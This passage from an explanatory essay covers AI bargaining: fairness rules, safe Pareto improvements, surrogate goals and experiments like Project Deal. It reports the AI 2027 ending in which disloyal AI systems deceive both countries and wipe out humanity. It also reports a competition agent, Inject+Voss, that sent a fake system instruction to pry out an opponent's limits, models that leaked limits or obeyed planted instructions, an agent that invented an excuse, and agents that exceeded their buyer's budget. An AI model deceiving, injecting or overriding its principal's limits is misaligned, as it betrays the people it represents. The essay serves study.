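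The enforcement method resembles Forethought's jointly built enforcer. The two systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold the treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips in stages, starting with the most important. If one side broke the deal when 30% of the chips had been replaced, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of the other side's. Neither side has to find every hidden chip, because once Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips, it will help find the rest.

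However, Consensus-1 enforces whatever its designers build into it. In the other ending, both AI systems are disloyal. They present Consensus-1 as serving both countries, but it serves the two systems instead. In 2030, it wipes out humanity.

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend either ending. Rodriguez and Cox describe a later scenario by the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants all the major world powers to join such a deal. A slowdown could give the two countries more time to negotiate before either was sure of winning, though it wouldn't settle who gets what.

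## Two AI negotiators with different ideas of a fair split

Suppose Alice and Bob each send an AI negotiator to divide one unit of a resource. If Alice gets a share x, it is worth x to her, and the remainder is worth √(1 − x) to Bob. Both get 0 if the talks fail. The numbers are the same as in the earlier tariff negotiation, with Alice in the European Union's place.

The two negotiators can agree on all these facts and still disagree about the right split, because several reasonable rules give different answers:

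| Rule | Alice's share | Bob's share | Utilities (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500, 0.707 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618, 0.618 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667, 0.577 |
| Highest total utility | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750, 0.500 |

If Alice's negotiator insists on the Nash solution and Bob's insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky, Alice demands 0.667 of the resource and Bob demands 0.382. The demands add up to 1.049, so there is no deal and neither gets anything, even though the demands exceed the resource by less than 5%.

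If the negotiators swapped rules, Alice would ask for 0.618 and Bob for 0.333, leaving about 0.05 unclaimed. Their demands conflict only when each negotiator uses the rule that favors its own principal, which is likely if the principals choose the rules.

Insisting is risky if each negotiator must choose one of these two rules without knowing the other's choice. Demanding 0.667 is better for Alice only if Bob's negotiator is at least 93% likely to accept 0.333. The threshold for Bob is also about 93%. Both negotiators could be that confident, but at least one would be wrong.

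Splitting the difference would give Alice about 0.64, but if one negotiator is known to do this, the other has a reason to start with a higher demand.

### Learning agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested this kind of clash in 2021 with agents that learned to play simple games. In one game, two agents repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky gives more to the agent who would get only 1 from Bach. Tossing a coin between the two concerts gives the highest product of expected payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

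In a harder game, the agents collected coins on a grid. Some coins required both agents to step on them at once. Always taking these gave the highest total reward but favoured one agent. Other coins rewarded only the agent of the matching colour. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total reward and others to limit inequality as well, then paired agents that had trained separately. A pair scored 1 if it did as well as possible by at least one of these standards, and 0 if cooperation failed.

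Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents maximised the total and 0.95 when both limited inequality. When the agents followed different rules, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped rules. The likely reason, as with Alice and Bob, is that only one of the two arrangements gave each agent the rule that suited it.

The agents made the clash worse by mistaking a different idea of fairness for cheating. They had learned in training to cooperate until the other agent cheated and then to punish it, so they punished partners that were following a different fair rule.

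Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents, which could follow either rule. Such an agent punished its partner only after checking that the partner wasn't following the other rule. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.91, and making only the other flexible raised it to 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up following an inflexible partner's rule, so a developer who expects others to build flexible agents has a reason to build an inflexible one.

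These agents knew each other's rewards and had only two rules to choose from. Negotiators for two companies might also disagree about the facts, or about what each company wants. Some of the same researchers have since tested, with language models, a way to make failed negotiations less harmful.

### How demands become locked in

People usually soften their demands when talks are about to fail. An AI system might be unable to if it has already bound itself to a demand in a way that others can verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a model of this in June 2026 (DiGiovanni, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*). In the model, each agent chooses a *program*, a bargaining procedure that can respond to the other agent's program.

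The model has two phases, separated by a time T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before T, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit to limits on its program, such as never accepting less than 50%.
- It can open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments.

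After T, the agents bargain. Each reports what it demands and which *outside option* it will take if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a fight. An outside option resembles a disagreement point, except that the agent chooses it and can use it as a threat. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they are incompatible, as when one agent has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, both take their outside options.

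The commitments can be conditional, so the first agent to commit doesn't automatically win. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two programs disagree.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes how two such systems could both mistakenly commit to incompatible demands. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource but needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either sees the other's commitment. Either system could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

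Whether each system risks demanding the larger share depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each can demand either 60% or 40%, gets nothing if the demands total more than 100%, and values every percentage point equally. Demanding 60% is the better choice if the other is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40%. If each puts that chance at 70%, both demand 60% and get nothing. They are overconfident, like the two governments that each expect to win a race, but each misjudges the other's strategy rather than its strength.

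Standard game theory usually rules out such a clash by assuming a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other side actually does. DiGiovanni's model drops that assumption, but it does assume that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact. It also leaves out the choices of the people who build the agents. The model has no equations or probabilities, so it can explain how a clash might happen but not how often.

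### A simulated war in place of a real one

Even if nobody can guarantee that demands will be compatible, the parties can agree to make a clash less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

Suppose two states, North and South, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If their demands clash, they will go to war. Each side loses 20 by fighting, and the winner takes the territory. They agree to bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement, but to replace any war with an accurate simulation and abide by its result.

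| What happens | Payoffs without the agreement (North, South) | Payoffs with it (North, South) |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that North gets 55 and South gets 45 | 55, 45 | 55, 45 |
| Their demands clash and North wins | 80, −20 | 100, 0 |
| Their demands clash and South wins | −20, 80 | 0, 100 |

Neither state is worse off in any row, and both gain 20 whenever there would have been a war. They don't need to agree on a fair division or on who would win. If each is 90% sure of victory, each expects a real war to be worth 70, so no fixed division of 100 can satisfy both. But each expects the simulated war to be worth 90, so both would accept it.

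This makes the agreement very different from the cake bet, which Alice and Bob both want only because they disagree about the colour. Replacing the war is better for both states under any shared belief that war has some chance of happening, so the agreement easily passes the no-betting test. But the states would still be betting on the simulation, and one of them would get nothing.

A lottery weighted by each state's chance of winning would be simpler, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses one as an example. But the states would have to agree on the odds. A simulation avoids this if both states trust it, but that is hard when each has military secrets to protect. The loser must also hand over territory it could still fight for, which raises the enforcement problems that the United States and China would face.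 The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a historical precedent but notes important differences.

### When each side has its own reason to agree

Making conflict less destructive can make people bargain harder. Suppose North has a 60% chance of winning a war, and South would have accepted 35 out of 100 to avoid one. A real war would do 20 in damage to South, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to South, less than the 35 it gets by accepting. A simulated war does no damage, so it is worth 40 to South, which would now prefer to refuse the deal. North would have received 65 from the deal and now expects only 60.

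The agreement is therefore safe only if both states bargain as if war still meant a loss of 20. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls one version of this condition *participation independence*, which means that a party makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had rejected the safe Pareto improvement. A party that can verify this about its opponent has much less to fear from taking part.

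This may not be enough. An AI system might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but only because it expected the agreement to make conflict less damaging. If it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse, it might have demanded 50%. The Center calls the stricter condition that rules this out *foreknowledge independence*, and is unsure whether it is necessary. If it is, developers may have to put the improvement in place before their systems make any other bargaining commitments.

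Either condition is hard to check, because it concerns what a system would have done in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that each side can read the other's program. They study a game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals:

| Time slot | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
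| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen. DiGiovanni and colleagues give each assistant a *renegotiation program*, which works out what the assistants' original programs would have done against each other. If the result is wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, the assistants adopt it. Otherwise, they keep the original result. Here the programs could propose slot 3, which gives each principal a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

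The offer works partly because slot 3 is a poor outcome. The second principal gets 1 from slot 3, the same as if their assistant gave in and accepted slot 1, so the offer doesn't reward the second assistant for holding out. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be worth 2 to each principal, but offering it would make holding out better than giving in.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate to this level. Each player is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto optimal outcome, which is 1 in the meeting game. They also show that no higher guarantee is possible in general, because the players might have beliefs that lead them to accept nothing better.

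The guarantee doesn't help Alice and Bob, because Alice would get 0 whether she gave in completely or the talks failed. The guarantee matters when conflict could be worse than surrender. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI system demands 50% of the control over a future system's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both would instead try to seize control without such a device, which is still dangerous but which both prefer to destruction.

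The proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently and that nobody expects punishment for being willing to renegotiate. The Center says its main argument doesn't seem to need independent choices, though its work on this is unpublished. It also says one of the paper's algorithms needs repair. The algorithm offers a fallback even to opponents that bargain harder because of the offer, so they have little to lose.

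The parties may also want different improvements. North expects 60 from a simulated war and 50 from a coin toss, while South expects 40 from the simulation and 50 from the coin toss. On average, both options are better than a real war, but North prefers the simulation and South prefers the coin toss. If neither gives way, the war goes ahead. Researchers call this the *selection problem*, and it brings back the disagreement about fairness that the parties were trying to avoid.

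### Decoys for threats and pretend games

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement works by changing what an AI agent cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves a market. The business could give its AI agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to attract threats. For example, the agent might care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get its way. If the agent refused and the rival carried out the threat, the business would lose nothing.

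Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. They wanted the models to give in to both kinds of threat equally often. If a model gave in less often to threats to burn money, the company would have a reason to keep making ordinary threats.

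Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much less well than either training the model further on examples or splitting the task into three separate prompts. In the three-prompt method, the model checked whether a message contained a decoy threat, rewrote any decoy threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten message without being told about surrogate goals. The training and three-prompt methods were about equally good at making the model respond to decoy threats as it would to ordinary ones. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects because it left messages without decoy threats unchanged.

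The experiment used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained in April 2024. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. The scenarios test only the agent receiving the threat, but the method would fail in practice if the rival did not believe that the agent cared about burned money.

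A third approach lets the parties play a pretend game first. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proposed these *token games*, in which the parties bind themselves to real actions that depend on the pretend result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the parties. They use a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve:

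| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares and the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves and the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. As Nash explained, rescaling utilities in this way does not change the preferences they describe, so the players should make the same choices in both games, whatever those would have been. No result is worse for either player than it was in the original game. The better payoffs are possible because the original game also contains an option that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, which the second player would never normally choose. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, they use this option and the first pays the second 3.

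Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often such improvements exist, using 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. With earlier methods, about 6% to 9% of the games had an improvement. With token games and payments, 46% did, but about 71% of these improvements could benefit only one of the players. Payments also made the selection problem harder, because players can use them to argue over who gets the gains. The figures are useful for comparing the methods, but they don't predict how often the methods would help in real negotiations, where payoffs aren't random.

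When payments are not enough, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell a bet to an outsider. In a slightly different version of Chicken, the players commit to an outcome worth 6 in total, whatever happens in the token game. If both dare in the token game, they still receive −9 each, and the outsider receives the remaining 24. If each player dares one time in six, the bet is worth 24 × 1/36 = 0.67 on average. The players split the price of the bet and avoid the real crash. But the outsider profits when they choose badly, so the scheme requires that the outsider cannot influence them.

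### Would highly capable AIs simply find the deal?

Even very intelligent negotiators might still fail to reach a deal, although failure wastes something that both sides wanted. AI negotiators might have tools that people lack. For example, two AI systems that can read each other's programs could each promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. This works when both sides already agree on which outcome they want.

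Fair demands also have the advantage that more kinds of opponents will accept them. Negotiators can make greed unprofitable without refusing every unfair offer. Suppose Bob's negotiator thinks Alice should get 0.618, but Alice's negotiator demands 0.667. If Bob's negotiator accepts 92% of the time, Alice can expect about 0.613, so she gains nothing from demanding more than 0.618, and the talks fail only 8% of the time. If her negotiator demanded 0.9, Bob's would have to refuse almost a third of the time to have the same effect.

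Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed another method. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair and then offers a series of outcomes that are worse for both sides, until they reach one that both accept. Neither side gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and they waste only part of the gains from a deal.

In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that such methods help if everyone uses them. But a system that expects its opponent to back down anyway may refuse to use them, for fear that the opponent will demand more once a failed negotiation does less damage, as South did when war stopped doing any damage. DiGiovanni's broader point is that a conflict can turn out to be wasteful even though each side thought beforehand that the risk was worth taking.

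DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that more intelligence does not remove the reason to take that risk. Bob's system could read Alice's program before choosing its own, then make a compatible demand. But her program might demand more from any system that had looked first, since looking suggests a willingness to adapt. Bob's system could instead choose without looking and include a clause that lowers its demand if the two clash. But her program might demand more from any program with such a clause. Bob's system may therefore prefer to commit without looking or including the clause, and accept the risk of conflict.

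The two systems might avoid this if they reasoned so similarly that each could expect the other to reach the same conclusion. DiGiovanni doubts that all capable systems would be this similar. Even if they shared a theory of how to make decisions, they might have different evidence or describe the problem differently. An opponent's record in small disputes may also be a poor guide to what it will do when the stakes are enormous.

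These arguments show only that failure is possible. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. The Center worries that people or early AI systems could rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This sensible precaution could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when nobody was available to approve it. The Center also reports that current models are "mostly poor" at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

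A simpler problem with the claim that capable AIs would find the efficient deal is that there are several efficient deals. All four splits in Alice and Bob's table are Pareto optimal, and greater intelligence doesn't determine which of them is fair. It could help both negotiators see that a 5% gap isn't worth losing everything over, so small differences between reasonable rules seem unlikely to cause many negotiations to fail. A more serious danger is that a system locks in a large demand early, before it can verify what the other side has done.

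Developers could reduce that danger by agreeing on a fairness rule before their systems make any commitments, when the developers can still talk and change their minds. But if Alice's developer already knew that the Nash solution would give Alice more, the two developers could have the same argument as their negotiators.

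## How well AI agents represent people: the Project Deal market

Two AI negotiators can agree on what is fair and still reach a bad deal for one of the people they represent, because that person's negotiator bargains poorly or has misunderstood what the person wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to both problems. In December 2025, Anthropic let copies of its AI model, Claude, buy and sell its employees' belongings.

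### A market run by agents

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's Slack, without consulting the people they represented.

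The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

At the same time, Anthropic ran three other markets with the same people, goods and instructions, without telling participants how the four differed or which one was real. In two of the four, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Some people therefore had a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another.

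### What the weaker model cost

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

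Some differences are less clear. Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that could be chance. Anthropic also warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items. The estimated difference for the same item is less than half as large.

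A few dollars can still be a large part of what two people are bargaining over. Suppose a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $25, so a sale gains them $10 in total. A price of $20 splits that gain evenly. If a better agent gets the seller another $2.68, the price rises by only 13%, but the seller's share of the gain rises from 50% to 77%.

Telling an agent to be tough did not make up for a weaker model. One employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less than other buyers.

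### What participants noticed

Afterwards, the participants saw their results from all four markets and rated them. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

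Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is thin. The rating scale had "unfair" at both ends, so opposite complaints cancel out in the average. With only 28 people, the usual statistical test could rule out chance only if at least 20 preferred Opus. Some people may also have noticed the worse prices but cared more about which things they got.

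Even so, these participants could compare four versions of the same negotiation, whereas Bob would see only one in a real negotiation. If people have trouble spotting a weak agent even when they can compare, Bob is unlikely to find out that a better negotiator would have got him more.

Project Deal was also very different from a negotiation over control. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They traded with colleagues, using money the company had given them, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. The owner of the bike had a one-time loss of at most $27, whereas a principal with a weak negotiator might accept a small share of control that it could never renegotiate.

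### Learning what a principal wants

Claude bought one employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had matched his taste but didn't account for a second board being worth much less to him than the first. Another agent made up a story about moving house to explain its slow reply.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how well an AI can learn someone's preferences. They asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these correctly from each person's earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

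Just two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions participants wrote. The problem was mostly how participants wrote them, since AI-written instructions worked about as well as the full set of choices. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

Even the better agent was wrong about a quarter of the time, though the task involved only sums of money and stated probabilities. People whose choices don't fit expected utility theory were the hardest to predict, especially from what they wrote. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so no utility function can produce both preferences under expected utility theory. An AI negotiator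 for this person would have no accurate utility function to put into a bargaining solution or Critch's belief-weighted rule.

People can also get unequal results when they all want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used car. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. All participants were trying to get as much of it as possible, and they could test their instructions before submitting them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves.

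According to Imas and colleagues, the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and people's personal characteristics for about 17%. Better models made little difference. The researchers call the ability to instruct an AI well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

This seems to contradict Project Deal, where the model mattered and the instructions did not. The interviews may explain the difference. Claude questioned all the employees in much the same way, which could have helped those who are bad at writing instructions, whereas the car bargainers had to write their own. Anthropic also tested only whether instructions were aggressive, and instructions can be good or bad in many other ways.

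### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A principal who doesn't trust an AI to negotiate alone could use it only for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a trading game. The 243 participants played in groups of three, with coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns to propose trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, without knowing what the chips were worth to the others.

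Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the help on any turn. The last column shows how much each kind of help changed a group's total gain, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. Groups without AI had achieved 0.537 of that maximum.

| Kind of help | How it works | Players who preferred it | Change in group gain |
|---|---|---|---|
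| Adviser | The AI suggests a move, which the player can change | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | The player drafts a move and the AI comments on it | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | The AI moves for the player, who cannot veto it | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. Players liked the adviser best, although it barely improved their results and the delegate appeared to help most. The delegate's advantage is uncertain, because it is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for three comparisons, and because the figure for groups without AI comes from an earlier experiment.

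*Choose Your Agent* attributes the gap to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31% of players changed their offer after hearing from the coach. Time pressure probably contributed, since the model used more than ten of the 60 seconds players had per turn.

The filter might be worth keeping in longer relationships. Players tended to favour small, even trades, which *Choose Your Agent* describes as a way to build trust. Trust brings little reward in a nine-turn game between strangers, but two governments sharing an AI system for decades would depend on it. As a compromise, the paper suggests letting the delegate act unless its principal objects within a set time.

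Everyone in a group had access to the same model, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one side has a better delegate. It also provides better evidence about the group's total gain than about each person's own. Players who never used the delegate to make offers did slightly better on average than those who did, perhaps because good bargainers chose to play for themselves.

### When one negotiator is better

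In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Sellers with a weaker model earned 7% to 14% less than in deals between two copies of a strong model, and buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more. The models are now old, but larger models in the same family consistently got better deals, so the problem could persist as long as some people can afford better models than others.

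Some agents ignored their principals' limits, and the worst model agreed to pay more than its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. In a negotiation over control, the equivalent would be accepting less than the principal would get without a deal. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A principal who honestly told its agent how little it would accept might therefore end up with less.

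The largest test of negotiating skill so far is a competition organized by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a colleague at Johns Hopkins University. They invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then conducted 180,098 negotiations (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Some were only about price. Others covered several issues, such as the terms of a job or a lease, so both sides could gain by conceding on one issue to get more on another.

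Friendly agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although forceful agents earned more points than friendly ones in negotiations that ended in a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and did poorly because other agents kept walking away. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its aims, priorities and walkaway point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

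Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used a trick that would hardly work on a person. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction and asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one. It also promised that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then rejected any offer worse than what the other agent had revealed.

This made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but the agents it faced gave it some of the lowest satisfaction ratings in the competition. The organizers counted those ratings, which hurt its final ranking. Two parties dividing control of the future might negotiate only once, and neither would lose points for leaving the other dissatisfied.

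A leak like this can wipe out a principal's gain from a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and both get nothing without a deal. If Bob's negotiator reveals that he would accept $1, Alice's negotiator can demand $99. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) found that a single revealing sentence cut a simple rule-based agent's gain from 0.70 to zero. In the same tests, 17 open-weight language models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, they followed it 5% to 57% of the time.

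Bob could lose in this way even if he knew as much about the world as Alice. His negotiator would have revealed something about him, and he might never read the transcript.

A principal may also lose out simply because an AI represents it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but each saw the others labelled as either human or AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round.

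Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion from deals, and it remained when all three players agreed. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference. The players didn't know their own labels, so those who earned less could not have known why. A small state that sent an AI to bargain with human diplomats might face the same disadvantage, although the experiment doesn't show how AI negotiators treat each other.

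### From a lower price to a lower weight

Under the belief-weighted rule, a better negotiator can win its principal a larger starting weight. If Alice's negotiator wins her a starting weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, she starts with 1.5 times Bob's weight. In the earlier sensor example, where Alice correctly expects a signal 60% of the time and Bob expects one 50% of the time, she would typically need about 20 observations to reach the same ratio from equal weights through better predictions.

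If the sensor keeps running, Alice's head start soon matters much less than the predictions. But if Alice and Bob make the same predictions, their weights never change, so Bob's poor start lasts as long as the agreement does. The division would then depend entirely on how well their agents negotiated.

A slightly higher starting weight doesn't always change what a person gets. In the original cake example, the robot makes the same bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 0.18 and 0.82, so she gains nothing from having a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the agent can divide resources into shares of any size and both owners have logarithmic utility, a weight of 0.6 gives her 60% of everything instead of half.

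The negotiator also has to report what its principal believes, and the rule scores the report. Suppose Bob expects a signal 60% of the time, just as Alice does, but his negotiator records 50%. After about 230 observations, he will typically have 1% of the weight, as if he had held the mistaken belief himself. To find the cause, he would have to compare the record with what he believed at signing.

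These experiments provide almost no evidence on how often an AI would make such a mistake. Ellis and Huang told people the probabilities in each lottery, so their agents only had to learn what people wanted. The interviews in Project Deal were about goods, prices and negotiating style.

### Helping the weaker side

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposals for reducing inequality between agents: guaranteeing everyone a basic service, and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. It predicts that neither will be easy. Two governments could agree to use the same model, but the one with the better model would have to give up its advantage, and each would need to trust that the shared model did not favour the other.

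Principals could also test their negotiators in advance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares the deals that AI agents make with those that game theory predicts for rational bargainers. The comparison shows whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side or wasted it, which a principal can't tell from the deal alone. But testers need a practice negotiation in which they know what each side wants. An agent that does well there may still misunderstand its real principal.

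Another option is a neutral AI that works for both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed, an AI interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Pairs adopted the revised deal 87% of the time. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not.

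The interviews come after the deal because people then have less reason to keep secrets. A buyer who needs the domain urgently would hide this while negotiating the price, but can admit it once the price is fixed. People who share an agent might be more guarded, since anything they admitted could be used against them if they renegotiated.

The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs had overlooked. A service like this can find gains that both sides missed, but if a principal's negotiator had already settled for a poor share, the principal would probably keep that share.

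## The cases compared: what a bargaining rule should satisfy

A neutral AI can find gains that two parties have missed, but whether they should pursue a gain depends partly on where it comes from. The table compares seven of the bargains described so far.

| Case | Source of the gain | Who bears the loss | Could the loser have known better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and cake | Different beliefs | Whoever backed the wrong colour | No, though each knew that the other disagreed |
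| Shared agent with a sensor | Different beliefs, again and again | The worse predictor | Partly, by giving the other's forecast some credence |
| Podcast | Different beliefs, from unequal information | The guest and the neighbour | The guest could, if the host had spoken up |
| Pillow | Different beliefs | The loser, and the pair as a whole | Both knew that the bet would ruin the pillow |
| United States and China | Shared uncertainty | Whichever country would have won the race | No |
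| Two AI negotiators | A resource that neither side gets without a deal | Both, if their demands clash | Yes, by comparing fairness rules first |
| Project Deal | Different values | The person with the weaker agent | Not easily, from a single negotiation |

Some of these losses are only missed gains. People with weaker agents in Project Deal still gained from trading, and the country that would have won the race gives up something it couldn't count on when it signed.

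If both parties held the same beliefs, they would still want a deal whose gain comes from different values or shared uncertainty, but not one whose gain comes only from different beliefs. The two kinds of deal can nevertheless look identical to a machine. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, two people each start with an apple and a banana. The first values an apple as much as two bananas, and the second values a banana as much as two apples, so they trade until the first has both apples and the second has both bananas. In a companion example, two people start with $1 each. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will be above $100 in a year, and the other thinks the chance is 1/3. They bet their dollars on it, so whoever is right ends up with $2 and the other with nothing.

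The utility numbers in the two examples are the same, so a bargaining solution gives the same result in both. A shared agent could tell the examples apart only if it knew which numbers came from tastes and which came from credences.

The belief-weighted rule also does not use the last column of the table. It reduces a principal's weight by the same amount whether they were careless, misled or unlucky, although spectators in experiments often treat such losses differently.

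### The cake under rival rules

The cake example shows what the owners give up under each rule. We assume that utility rises linearly between the values given earlier, so a quarter of the cake is worth 10 and three quarters are worth 25. The last column shows each owner's expected utility if both think red and green are equally likely.

| Rule | Each owner expects | What the two owners actually get | Each expects at even odds |
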